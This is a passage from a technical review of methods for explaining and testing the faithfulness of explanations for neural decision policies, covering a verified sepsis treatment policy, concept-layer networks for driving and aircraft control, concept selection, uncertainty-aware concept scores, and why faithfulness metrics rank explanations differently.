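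Constraints that link several features can change which features count as relevant or necessary. Suppose again that the game displays an icon $c$ whenever the agent has the key, and that the policy ignores the icon. With the constraint $c=h$, both $\{k,h\}$ and $\{k,c\}$ are minimal sufficient sets. The icon becomes relevant, and "has the key" is no longer necessary, because fixing the icon also fixes whether the agent has the key. It is therefore safer to add constraints on single inputs first and, as with Shapley values, to treat linked inputs as one concept.

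A constraint must also be true. If someone records a rare signal as always zero, the solver will "prove" that it is irrelevant.

### A sepsis policy with one input removed

Another way to avoid impossible states is to list the possible ones and run the policy on each. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) does this with a simulation of sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The simulation is based on about 17,000 patient records and has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 measurements, plus one starting state. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

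Gross trained a neural network to copy the best possible policy and then refined it with reinforcement learning. A program called a model checker followed every path patients could take under the network's policy and calculated their exact probability of survival. That probability was 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve in the simulation. The worst possible policy would give 0.633.

To find out what the network relied on, Gross removed one input at a time by setting all its first-layer weights to zero, then recalculated survival with the model checker. Removing the total fluid dose of the previous four hours lowered calculated survival the most. A second method, which shuffles one input's values between states and measures how the choice of action changes, ranked the same input first in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross concludes that the policy may mostly continue or adjust the last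 dose instead of responding to the patient's condition.

The two methods support each other, since one measures outcomes and the other measures actions. But survival is an indirect measure of what determines an action, because if two treatments are equally good, removing an input could switch the policy from one to the other without affecting survival. Setting an input's weights to zero also has the same effect as setting the input to zero, so it misses zeros that carry information, such as a previous dose of no fluid.

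The concern about the policy's reasons is plausible but untested. No policy does better in the simulation. Each clinical state there has one fixed set of measurements, so the previous dose may help the network identify the state. That link between dose and state might not hold for real patients. Gross could test the concern by changing the previous dose, keeping the other measurements the same, and checking whether the chosen treatment is still suitable.

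### How far these methods scale

The planning study and the sepsis study have opposite limits. Selvey and colleagues' solver can cover a very large number of states because it never lists them, but it has to account for every unit in the network. Standard networks were too large for the solver, so the study used specially trained sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. Solver calls also tended to get harder as the explanation shrank, since fewer fixed conditions leave more states to rule out. For an Atari agent with 28,224 pixel inputs, explaining a single action this way would take 28,224 solver calls on a much larger network.

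Gross's method only has to run the network, so four layers of 512 units caused no difficulty. The method is limited by the number of states. The software builds only the part of the simulation that the policy can reach, which here reduced the possible transitions from 112,821 to 35,045 but still included all 717 states. The method also requires a fixed list of actions and a policy without memory.

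Simpler models are much easier to explain exactly. Létoffé and colleagues note that fast algorithms can find a minimal sufficient set for several types of classifier, including decision trees. The SCoBots that played Pong chose their moves with a decision tree, so a researcher could compute an exact reference set for each one.

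## Driving and flying policies with a concept layer

Neural policies are harder to read than decision trees, but researchers can make one partly readable by splitting it in two. The first part turns the observation $x$ into values for $J$ named concepts, such as "close to cyclist". The second part, called the head, computes the action from those values and receives nothing else:

$$c = g(x), \qquad a = h(c_1,\dots,c_J)$$

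Researchers usually call such a network a concept bottleneck model. Because the action depends only on the concept values, they can switch one value, hold the others fixed and record whether the action changes. This tests whether the concept is necessary for the action without editing any pixels.

The concept here is a value inside the network, and it may not match what is on the road. If a car brakes because its network registers a cyclist who isn't there, "close to cyclist" determines the action, but an expert who labelled the scene would leave that concept out of the reference set.

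### Explanations for a safety driver

Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, used a concept layer in a real car. Their Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, leaves a trained driving network unchanged and adds a concept layer and a new head, which learn to predict the concepts and imitate the original network's driving. Measures of driving quality changed by less than 1 per cent.

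Kenny and colleagues tested the car in three situations. Zewe (2026) reports in *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that the tests took place on a private track and that CW-Net's explanations helped safety drivers predict the car's behaviour more accurately. Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study in which 120 people rated how far they agreed with a driver's mistaken idea of what the car was doing. Agreement averaged 3.37 with the explanations and 5.46 without them.

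The online result is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a convincing but false explanation could also lead people to drop a mistaken idea. The drivers' predictions are better evidence because they can be checked against the car's next move, but improved predictions do not guarantee faithfulness.

CW-Net's concept predictions were right only 54 per cent of the time on average, but its explanations can still be faithful, as the imaginary cyclist illustrates. A driver may even benefit most from an explanation that names something absent, because it reveals what the car is reacting to. High accuracy would not guarantee faithfulness, since a network can predict a concept correctly and then make little use of it.

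### Training concepts to have causal effects

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) measured how much networks use the concepts they predict. In November 2026 they compared CW-Net with a successor, the Causal Concept Wrapper Network (CCW-Net), on two simulated control tasks.

In the first task, one aircraft follows another through a series of manoeuvres by adjusting its pitch and roll. The four concepts come from pilots' vocabulary. In "lead pursuit" the following aircraft's nose points ahead of the other aircraft, and in "lag pursuit" it points behind. The other two concepts are "climb" and "dive". Exactly one concept from each pair applies at any moment. The second task, CarRacing, is a driving game seen from above, with the concepts "straight", "left" and "right".

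CW-Net represents each concept as a single number. CCW-Net can use a vector instead, with 16 numbers per concept for the aircraft. Training pushes the vector's length towards 1 when the concept is present and towards 0 when it is absent. The vector's direction can encode details, such as how the aircraft is climbing. A vector of zeros adds nothing directly to the action, but it slightly changes how the head weights the other concepts.

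CCW-Net's training also penalises violations of three conditions. Let $M_j$ be the vector for concept $j$, $M$ all the vectors together, and $\Delta_j$ the change in output when concept $j$ alone is switched on from zero.

1. **Necessity:** replacing an inactive concept's vector with one it might have when active should not change the output: $h(M_{j\leftarrow \tilde M_j}) = h(M)$.
2. **Sufficiency:** the separate contributions of the active concepts should add up to the expert's action $Y$: $h(0) + \sum_{j\ \text{active}} \Delta_j = Y$.
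3. **Independence:** switching on all the concepts together should have the same effect as adding up their separate effects: $h(M) - h(0) = \sum_j \Delta_j$.

An optional fourth penalty requires each active concept to contribute at least an equal share, because otherwise one active concept could contribute everything. The replacement vector $\tilde M_j$ comes from a separate network that learns what each concept's vector looks like when the concept is present and when it is absent.

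"Necessity" and "sufficiency" here differ from the definitions used so far. This necessity condition requires inactive concepts to have no effect, which is closer to the second half of the test. The sufficiency condition doesn't check whether the action stays fixed while other concepts vary.

### Swapping concepts between similar states

To measure the effects after training, Rountree and colleagues use neither the zero vectors nor the network that supplies replacements. They compare real test states. For the aircraft, one comparison works as follows:

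1. Take two sets of states that differ in one label, such as lead pursuit while climbing and lead pursuit while diving.
2. For a given test state, find similar states in each set and compute their concept vectors.
3. Start with the vectors from the climbing states and replace them with those from the diving states, one group at a time. Climb and dive form one group, so the head never receives a combination of labels that does not occur.
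4. Record how far each replacement moves the output, and average over every order of replacement. The result is a Shapley value for the change from climbing to diving.
5. Divide the size of each concept's effect by the sum of the sizes for all the concepts, then add up the shares of the active concepts.

The table gives the share of the effect that active concepts carried, in per cent, averaged over ten training runs.

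| Task | CCW-Net | CCW-Net without the causal penalties | Earlier design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 94.5 | 88.1 | 50.0 (CW-Net) |
| CarRacing | 89.8 | 87.5 | 33.1 (CW-Net) |
| Bird images | not trained | 91.3 | 41.6 (concept bottleneck model) |

On the aircraft task, CW-Net identified the type of pursuit with 91.2 per cent accuracy and distinguished climbing from diving with 98.2 per cent. Yet its active concepts accounted for only half the effect on its actions, the same share as if all four concepts mattered equally. A common measure of whether each part of a layer encodes a single concept also did not reveal the problem, since CW-Net scored 0.998 out of 1.

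Most of the improvement came from CCW-Net's architecture. The causal penalties added 6.4 percentage points on the aircraft task, but only 2.3 on CarRacing, which is within the variation between runs. When Rountree and colleagues trained CW-Net's architecture with the same penalties, its shares rose only to 51.7 and 37.2 per cent.

### What the shares leave out

For the aircraft, a concept's share comes only from comparisons in which its own label stays the same, so it omits the effect of changing that label, which matters most to the test under examination. For example, the share for lead pursuit measures how far its vector moves the controls when a climb becomes a dive, but not what happens when lead pursuit becomes lag pursuit.

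If the vector for lead pursuit were identical in every state where that concept was active, its share would be zero, even if switching to lag pursuit reversed the controls. The 94.5 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that inactive concepts have little influence, but weaker evidence that the active ones are necessary. The method already computes the effect of the swapped pair, so reporting it would take little extra work.

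CarRacing is different because every swap involves the active concept, which is credited with the whole pair's effect. If the remaining concept changes the output as much as the pair does in every comparison, the formula gives the active concept exactly one third. CW-Net's 33.1 per cent suggests that a concept absent from both sets of states mattered about as much as the pair whose labels changed. The shares reflect only the size of each effect, not its direction, so some of these effects may cancel out.

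In the bird test, the networks had to identify 200 species from 112 visual attributes, such as "has yellow belly", and Rountree and colleagues set each attribute to "absent" in turn. An average image has only about seven active attributes, so if all attributes had equal effects, the active ones would account for about 6 per cent of the total. In the ordinary concept bottleneck model, they accounted for 41.6 per cent. Its average active attribute had roughly ten times the effect of its average inactive one, but the 105 or so inactive attributes together still had the larger share.

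The small number of active attributes also makes the model's 97.7 per cent concept accuracy less impressive. Marking every attribute as absent would have been right about 94 per cent of the time.

### Information that the names do not convey

A model with a concept layer can use learned information outside its named concepts, a problem MIT News describes as information leakage. CCW-Net's vectors have ample room for such information. The aircraft network's squared error was about 0.12 with 16 numbers per concept and 0.41 with one. Knowing whether the aircraft is climbing or diving is evidently not enough to set its controls, and the rest of the vector supplies the missing information. An explanation that names "climb" may therefore identify the right vector without showing a pilot which information in it mattered.

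On CarRacing, the version of CCW-Net with the 89.8 per cent active share used one number per concept. Its error was 28 times CW-Net's, although both could complete the track. A version with 16 numbers per concept and a larger concept encoder had an error close to CW-Net's, but its active share was only 75.3 per cent.

The clearest evidence of leakage comes from a test in which Rountree and colleagues added a meaningless fifth concept, a placebo, to the aircraft network. Without the causal penalties, the placebo accounted for 98.2 per cent of the effect and the active concepts for 0.9 per cent. With the penalties, the placebo's share fell to 28.2 per cent. Concept accuracy was almost the same in both cases, so checking the concept predictions would not have shown which network's actions barely depended on its named concepts.

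The published shares imply that the placebo's label was always "absent". The placebo is therefore similar to the always-zero feature, except that only its label was always zero. Training pushes an absent concept's vector towards zero but doesn't necessarily make it exactly zero, and large weights in the head can amplify the small remaining variations.

Wrong labels also encourage leakage. When 10 per cent of the concept labels were wrong, the active share on the aircraft task fell from 97.3 to 71.6 per cent. (The starting figure is higher than the earlier 94.5 per cent because these networks had a larger encoder.) Accuracy on the type of pursuit fell only from 96.4 to 96.2 per cent. A likely reason is that noisy labels train the network to give an absent concept a value nearer 0.1 than 0. Rounding still gives the right answer, but the vector is now long enough to affect the action. Missing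 labels lowered the share much less, to 93.3 per cent when only a tenth of the data had labels.

Training explanations to match people's expectations does not prevent leakage either. Ji, Li and colleagues, in *Learning to Explain*, trained Atari agents to label patches of the screen with concepts, using human annotations as a guide. The agent's preference for action $i$ is a weighted sum:

$$\text{logit}_i = \sum_c \beta_{c,i}\,\gamma_c(x)$$

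Here $\gamma_c(x)$ is the average strength of concept $c$ over all the patches, and $\beta_{c,i}$ is a learned weight. Ji and colleagues prove that $\gamma_c$ reflects the concept's contribution to the action, so the action depends on the concept strengths. But averaging over patches discards their positions. A ball at the top of the Pong screen fills about as many patches as one at the bottom, so labels that matched the annotations perfectly would give nearly the same averages for both.

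The agent nevertheless scored 20.2 points out of 21. If the formula describes the whole policy, the concept strengths must vary with the ball's position in ways that the annotations do not. The human-like labels are plausible, but small deviations from them probably determine the agent's moves.

### Actions that depend on an absence

Rountree and colleagues assume that an inactive concept should have no effect, which is wrong in many tasks. In the earlier worked example, giving the agent the key changes its action, so "has the key" is necessary even when it is 0. CCW-Net's necessity condition would penalise the policy for this change and push it to ignore whether the agent has the key.

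The two control tasks partly avoid the problem because their concepts come in mutually exclusive sets. An aircraft that isn't climbing is diving, so an active concept always represents the absence of the other. A designer could do the same for the key by adding "lacks the key" to the list of concepts.

Even then, the training conditions are in tension. The necessity penalty replaces only one vector at a time, so it requires that activating "dive" while the aircraft is climbing should not change the action. Yet when the aircraft is diving, "dive" should contribute to the action. A head that only added up the concepts' contributions could not satisfy both requirements. CCW-Net's head can do so only by responding to "dive" differently when "climb" is also active, a combination that never occurs in flight.

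The evaluation treats absences differently from the training. If an absent concept's vector is close to zero in both sets of states, the swap detects no effect, even if the concept's presence would have changed the action. If the vector varies, the evaluation counts its effect as a fault. On CarRacing, the inactive concept "straight" accounted for about a quarter of the effect in both left and right turns. Its value might reflect how sharp the bend is, which would be a sensible basis for steering, but Rountree and colleagues do not report what it encodes.

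The bird test cannot detect informative absences either, because it sets every attribute to "absent", which changes nothing for those already absent. Switching each concept to its other value would treat presence and absence alike, but it could create impossible combinations. Mutually exclusive concepts would therefore have to switch together, as they do in the swap test.

### A new head on an old policy

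CW-Net and CCW-Net keep the original policy's earlier layers but replace its head, so switching a concept shows what the new head depends on. This is what engineers need to know if the wrapped network drives the car. It may not explain why the original network braked, because the original head could have reached the same action from information that the concept layer discards or rearranges.

Networks that perform similarly can still reach their outputs in different ways. The two placebo networks had almost the same squared error, 0.124 and 0.121, though one relied mostly on its named concepts and the other almost entirely on the placebo. The original head could differ from its replacement just as much. Driving metrics that change by less than 1 per cent are good evidence that adding CW-Net does little harm, but they cannot show that its concepts explain the policy it replaced.

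One check would be to change the scene instead of the concept layer. If removing cyclists from many simulated scenes changed both networks' actions in the same way, the explanation would be more likely to apply to the original policy too.

### Choosing concepts that separate decisions

A concept layer can represent only the concepts its designers list. When Rountree and colleagues removed "lag pursuit" from the aircraft network, the active share fell from 97.3 to 79.9 per cent. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (April 2026), Raman, Milani and Fang present a method for choosing the list automatically. They call a concept decision-relevant if dropping it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions.

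In one example, an agent moves around a loop of four positions and earns a reward of 1 at positions 1 and 3. It can use only one yes-or-no concept to choose its action. With "the position is even", it can move from even positions and stay at odd ones. With "the position is divisible by 3", it can't distinguish positions 1, 2 and 4, so it must do the same thing at all three, although it should stay at 1 and move from 2 and 4. The agent earns an average of 9.5 with the first concept and 9.1 with the second.

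For larger problems, the method uses $Q(s,a)$, the expected future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The distance between two states is the largest difference in that value for any action:

$$D_{s,s'} = \max_a \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\big|$$

The error of a set of concepts, $\epsilon$, is the largest distance between two states that the set cannot tell apart. The algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), works in three steps:

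1. Run a trained policy, record the states it visits and estimate $Q$ for them.
2. For each pair of states, compute the distance and note which candidate concepts would separate them.
3. Use an optimisation program to choose at most $k$ concepts that leave the smallest total distance between unseparated pairs. The chosen concepts must also separate a minimum share of the pairs that need different actions, normally 75 per cent.

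Raman and colleagues show that the best policy using the chosen concepts loses at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in expected reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. This guarantee is often too loose to help. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of only 0.01, the permitted loss is 200. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total.

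DRS provably finds the set with the smallest possible $\epsilon$ if the program separates pairs strictly in order of distance. This rule made results worse in CartPole, where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, and the practical version drops it. The practical version therefore reduces the total distance but may leave one very bad pair unseparated.

Raman and colleagues let DRS choose a quarter of the candidate concepts in five environments and gave the policies exact concept values. DRS beat the best of three simpler selection methods by 159 per cent in CartPole, 44 per cent in a simulation of insulin dosing, 28 per cent in the grid game MiniGrid and 5 per cent in Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network had to predict the concepts, DRS, a variant that allows for prediction errors, or both matched or beat the simpler methods in each of the four environments tested.

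On bird images, DRS chose the same 112 attributes that people had selected by hand from a list of 312. This is weak evidence for the principle behind DRS, because choosing the attributes that varied most gave the same 112.

The chosen concepts can serve as a reference set for what a good policy needs to distinguish, but not for a single action by one network. In MiniGrid, DRS selected three of the four concepts about the direction the agent was facing and none of the ten about the horizontal positions of the key and the door. Someone writing down the rules of the game would probably have included those positions.

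Redundant concepts make the definition ambiguous. If an icon appears whenever the agent has the key, dropping either concept merges no states, so neither counts as relevant while the other remains. In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly redundant, so ordinary play gives a learning algorithm little basis for selecting the ball over the paddle.

Raman and colleagues also corrected the network's concept predictions during play. In CartPole, correcting a random half of them raised the reward by 7 per cent, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30 per cent, so the policy must have used at least some of the concepts. But it received unrounded predictions, so it could also have used information beyond the yes-or-no answer for each concept.

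### Uncertainty in concept scores

Many robots run on networks without a concept layer. *Trustworthy Conceptual Explanations for Neural Networks in Robot Decision-Making* (Sagar, Taparia and colleagues, 2024) introduces BaTCAVe for these networks. BaTCAVe adds a measure of uncertainty to TCAV, the concept-based method from the study of planted cues. A user collects examples of a concept, such as dark objects, and a contrasting set. BaTCAVe records the network's internal values for both sets and looks for a direction that separates them. The score is the share of cases in which a small step in that direction would strengthen the chosen action.

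Several directions may separate the examples equally well. BaTCAVe therefore estimates a probability distribution over directions, samples from it and reports the average score with a standard deviation. Sagar and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- If the directions separate the examples poorly, the user should disregard the score.
- If they separate the examples well but give widely varying scores, the explanation is imprecise.
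- If they separate the examples well and the scores agree, the explanation is trustworthy.

"Trustworthy" is too strong for the third outcome. The standard deviation measures uncertainty about the concept's direction, but not whether a small step in that direction resembles anything that happens in a real scene. Like the plain gradient, the score can also miss the effect of a larger change.

In one experiment, Sagar and colleagues trained a small wheeled robot to avoid an orange box. Many of the 20 engineering students they surveyed expected the network to have learned the colour orange, but BaTCAVe indicated that it had learned to distinguish dark objects from light ones. When the researchers then varied the brightness of the orange object, the network's confidence changed. This intervention is stronger evidence than BaTCAVe's score, and it exposed the role of brightness, which would have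 been missing from a list of concepts based on the robot's task.

In the test of high and low scores, a concept can score low on BaTCAVe and still matter a great deal. A score near 0 usually means that the concept consistently weakens the action, although it can also mean that the slope is exactly zero. A concept with no consistent influence should score about 0.5, because a small step toward it would strengthen the action about half the time.

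For a robot arm that lifts a cube, information about the object scored 0.98 for vertical movement, with a standard deviation of 0.10, while the state of the gripper scored 0.39, with a standard deviation of 0.48. Values between 0 and 1 that average 0.39 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.49, so the gripper's individual scores were almost all close to 0 or 1. The average of 0.39 therefore does not mean that the gripper had a moderate influence. To find out whether the gripper mattered, a researcher would have to change its reading and record how the arm moves.

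## Why different tests rank the same explanation differently

Even if researchers agree on which concepts determined an action, they still need a way to measure how well an explanation gives those concepts high scores. The common measures can rank the same two explanations differently.

### Five measures

Let $\phi_i$ be the score of concept $i$, $D$ the reference set, and $S_k$ the $k$ concepts with the highest scores. The simplest measure is the share of the reference set that appears in the top $k$:

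$$\text{top-}k\text{ share} = \frac{|D \cap S_k|}{|D|}$$

The ROC area, which Puri and colleagues used to compare SARFA's scores with experts' marks, avoids having to choose $k$. It is the chance that a random concept from the reference set outscores a random concept from outside it ($\bar D$), with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{ROC area} = \frac{1}{|D|\,|\bar D|}\sum_{i\in D}\sum_{j\in \bar D}\Big(\mathbf 1[\phi_i>\phi_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[\phi_i=\phi_j]\Big)$$

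Both measures depend on how well the reference set is chosen. Suppose $x_1$ is a signal plus noise, $x_2$ is the noise alone, and a network computes $x_1-x_2$ to recover the signal. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026) calls inputs like $x_2$ suppressor variables, and lists popular methods that give them importance although they have no statistical link to the target. A reference set containing only inputs statistically linked to the target would leave out $x_2$, but changing $x_2$ changes the network's output, so a faithful explanation should include it.

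Other measures need no reference set, because they alter the input and observe the network. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them. Let $s(x)$ be the network's score for the action it chose, and $R$ the concepts that the explanation selects, usually its top $k$. Comprehensiveness is the drop in $s$ when the selected concepts are absent, and the sufficiency score is the drop when only they are present. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both in 2020 for networks that read text:

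$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency score} = s(x)-s(x^{R})$$

High comprehensiveness is good, but so is a low sufficiency score, because it means that the selected concepts support the action by themselves. Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures how badly the attribution scores predict changes in the output:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

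Here $I$ is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution that the researcher chooses. Low infidelity is good.

### When one cause would have been enough

Suppose an agent jumps if an enemy is near (A) or a pit is ahead (B), and both are true. A torch (C) is also in view but doesn't affect its action. If either the enemy or the pit were absent, the agent would still jump because of the other, so neither concept is necessary, but each is sufficient alone. A second agent opens a door only if it has the key (A) and is standing at the door (B). Again both are true and a torch is in view, but both A and B are necessary.

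Let $s$ be 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it does not, and let absent concepts have the value 0. Under "or", a cause raises $s$ by 1 if it is added before the other cause and leaves $s$ unchanged if it is added after. Under "and", it raises $s$ by 1 only if it is added second. The Shapley values are therefore ½, ½ and 0 under both rules. Removing one concept at a time distinguishes the rules, because removing A stops the "and" agent but not the "or" agent. The resulting scores are 0, 0, 0 under "or" and 1, 1, 0 under "and".

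The next table gives the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for different selections of concepts.

| Selected concepts | "Or": comprehensiveness | "Or": sufficiency score | "And": comprehensiveness | "And": sufficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under "or", an explanation that names only A gets the worst comprehensiveness score and the best sufficiency score. Under "and", the reverse is true. An explanation that names both causes gets the best score on both measures. But adding the torch, which is irrelevant, never makes either score worse, so these measures enforce the second half of the test (low scores for irrelevant concepts) only if the researcher limits how many concepts an explanation may select.

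Infidelity depends on which removals the researcher tries. In the table below, one column shows infidelity when the researcher removes one concept at a time, and the next shows it when every possible group of concepts is equally likely to be removed. The ROC area uses A and B as the reference set.

| Rule | Method | Scores for A, B, C | Infidelity, single removals | Infidelity, all groups | ROC area |
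|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Or | Shapley | ½, ½, 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Or | One at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| And | Shapley | ½, ½, 0 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 1 |
| And | One at a time | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |

When a test removes one concept at a time, the best possible explanation of the jump gives every concept a score of zero. The Shapley values rank first under both rules when the test removes concepts in groups.

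Under "or", Shapley values have a higher ROC area only because the reference set contains every logically relevant concept. If it contained only necessary concepts, it would be empty, and neither the ROC area nor the top-$k$ share would be defined. The test under examination also has no concept that must score high under "or". It requires only that the torch score low, so an explanation that scores every concept zero would pass.

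### Inputs that are already zero

The measures also work poorly for the earlier policy that goes right when $0.8k - 1.5h + 0.9v$ is positive. In the state $k=1$, $h=0$, $v=0$, the key's offset ($k$) and "has the key" ($h$) are necessary, and the velocity ($v$) is always zero. Suppose a researcher removes a concept by setting it to zero and uses $s$ as the logit. Selecting $k$ and $h$ gives a comprehensiveness of 0.8 and a sufficiency score of 0. Selecting $k$ and $v$ gives the same scores, so neither measure can distinguish $h$, whose zero value is informative, from $v$, which is always zero.

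Infidelity is even more lenient. If the researcher adds random noise to all three inputs, the plain gradient predicts every change in the output perfectly, so its infidelity is zero and its score of 0.9 for the velocity counts as correct. If the researcher tries only velocities that occur, the velocity never changes, so the formula multiplies its score by zero and any score would give the same result.

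The measures with a reference set detect the error. When the gradient's scores are ranked by size, the velocity comes above the key's offset, so the top-two share and the area under the ROC curve are both only 0.5. These measures detect the error because the reference set leaves out the velocity, and whoever chose the set had to know that the velocity was always zero.

### Logic gates in trained networks

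In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) tested 14 saliency methods on networks that had learned rules like these. They built 21 small datasets from AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true if exactly one input is true) and added inputs that had no effect on the answer. They trained convolutional networks and transformers, and based their main results on the roughly three quarters that reached 100 per cent accuracy.

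A written rule provides a better reference set here than it did in GetOut, because a network that gives the right answer for every combination of inputs has the same necessary inputs as the rule, however it computes the answer.

Schwenke and Atzmueller expected a good method to score every needed input above the highest-scoring irrelevant one. A true AND needs all its inputs, while a true OR needs only one true input. Integrated gradients did best but still failed this requirement in 26 per cent of cases, averaged over the two possible answers. KernelSHAP, a common approximation of Shapley values, failed it in 45 per cent, and the worst method failed it in 53 per cent.

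No method was reliable for any type of rule, and all struggled with XOR. If two inputs are each true half of the time, their XOR is true half of the time whether the first is true or false. Neither input is informative alone, so a separate score for each can't show how they work together. Schwenke and Atzmueller recommend scoring pairs or larger groups of inputs as well.

The other measures ranked the methods differently. One used each method's scores, averaged across the dataset, as weights to predict the network's answers. Integrated gradients was among the weaker methods on this measure. GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients at a late layer of the network, was among the best, even though it often scored needed inputs too low.

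Some of the scores counted as errors may be faithful. An irrelevant input can move the network's output from 0.98 to 0.96 without changing its answer, and a faithful explanation of that output should then give the input a small nonzero score. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that this affected their results. However, the error rates could also have been higher, because they chose the treatment of negative scores that produced the fewest errors for each method.

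### Three measures, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the ranking that another gives. Their example has four yes-or-no features, all present, and a network whose score is 20. Removing one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three explanations:

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency score (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
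|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation highest. The network in the example is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its score. But the score depends on combinations of features. Features 1 and 2 by themselves give a score of only 1, and adding feature 3 raises it to 19.

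If the agent acts whenever the score is at least 10, feature 1 is the only necessary feature, because removing it leaves 8, while removing any other leaves at least 17. The explanation that scores best on infidelity ranks feature 1 first, while those that score best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness both rank it third. Infidelity agrees with the test here because Shanklin and colleagues calculate it by removing one feature at a time, which is also how the test determines necessity.

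One example is enough to prove that reversals are possible, but it cannot show how often they happen. To explain why they happen, Shanklin and colleagues describe any test of faithfulness as a choice of three parts:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big]$$

The distribution $\nu$ determines which altered inputs to compare with the original. The rule $\ell$ determines which network responses count in the explanation's favour, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results, usually by averaging. Eight published measures can be written in this form. The two versions of infidelity in the enemy-and-pit example differ only in $\nu$, but they rank different explanations first.

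### Can the purpose settle the choice?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the tests disagree because they check different claims, not because they mismeasure a single quantity. The same list of scores could be read as a prediction of how the output will change, a ranking, or a way to select a few important features. In their view, the choice of which claim to test must depend on what the explanation is for.

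Loan refusals are one example. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. The Shapley values split the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would list the late payments and the inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

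An explanation's purpose narrows the choice of test but doesn't settle it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a refused applicant is best compared with one who only just qualified, since the notice should help people see where they fell short. But they leave open how to decide how much each factor contributed when factors interact. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one separately fails when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, because the penalty remains until both are corrected.

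Other researchers test the measures themselves, hoping to find the best one. Chan and colleagues, cited by Shanklin and colleagues, compared measures by how often they ranked faithful explanations above random ones. This can work when the truth is known. Zhang and colleagues used their hand-built colour-counting network to show that one popular test agreed with the true ranking much better than another.

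However, a measure could easily rank reasonable explanations above random ones and still rank two reasonable ones badly. When an enemy and a pit would each have caused the jump on its own, no single division of credit is correct. It is more realistic to look for the best measure for a specific question, such as whether changing one concept would change the action.

### Limits on what scores can reveal

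Some popular scores can be useless even for that question. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

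The difficulty arises even with a single feature. Completeness requires that feature's score to be $f(x)-f(x')$. Let $x=1$ and $x'=0$. One model's output rises from 0 to 1 early and is flat around $x=1$, so small changes to the feature there don't affect it. Another model's output stays at 0 until $x=0.9$, then climbs steeply through 1 at $x=1$. The feature gets a score of 1 in both models, because the score depends only on the outputs at the two endpoints.

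The general theorem concerns someone who uses a feature's score to decide between two hypotheses about how the output responds when that feature changes by up to a given amount. For instance, the output might stay constant or it might increase. The person's accuracy in the worst case satisfies

$$\text{true positive rate} + \text{true negative rate} \le 1$$

A coin toss achieves a sum of exactly 1. The theorem makes two assumptions:

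1. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes nearby values outside the range that the question covers.
2. The possible models include ones that behave as either hypothesis describes near the input and are piecewise linear (made of flat pieces joined together) elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The theorem covers the worst case, so trained networks might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with ten networks for each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. On tabular data, plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better, but on images every method was close to chance.

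The theorem does not rule out useful scores for linear models, which most methods explain correctly, or using plain gradients to predict the effect of very small changes. It also does not rule out querying the network directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, for ten features and a network whose output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 evaluations would detect, with no false alarms, over 90 per cent of cases in which a 5 per cent change in the features moves the output by more than 1 per cent.

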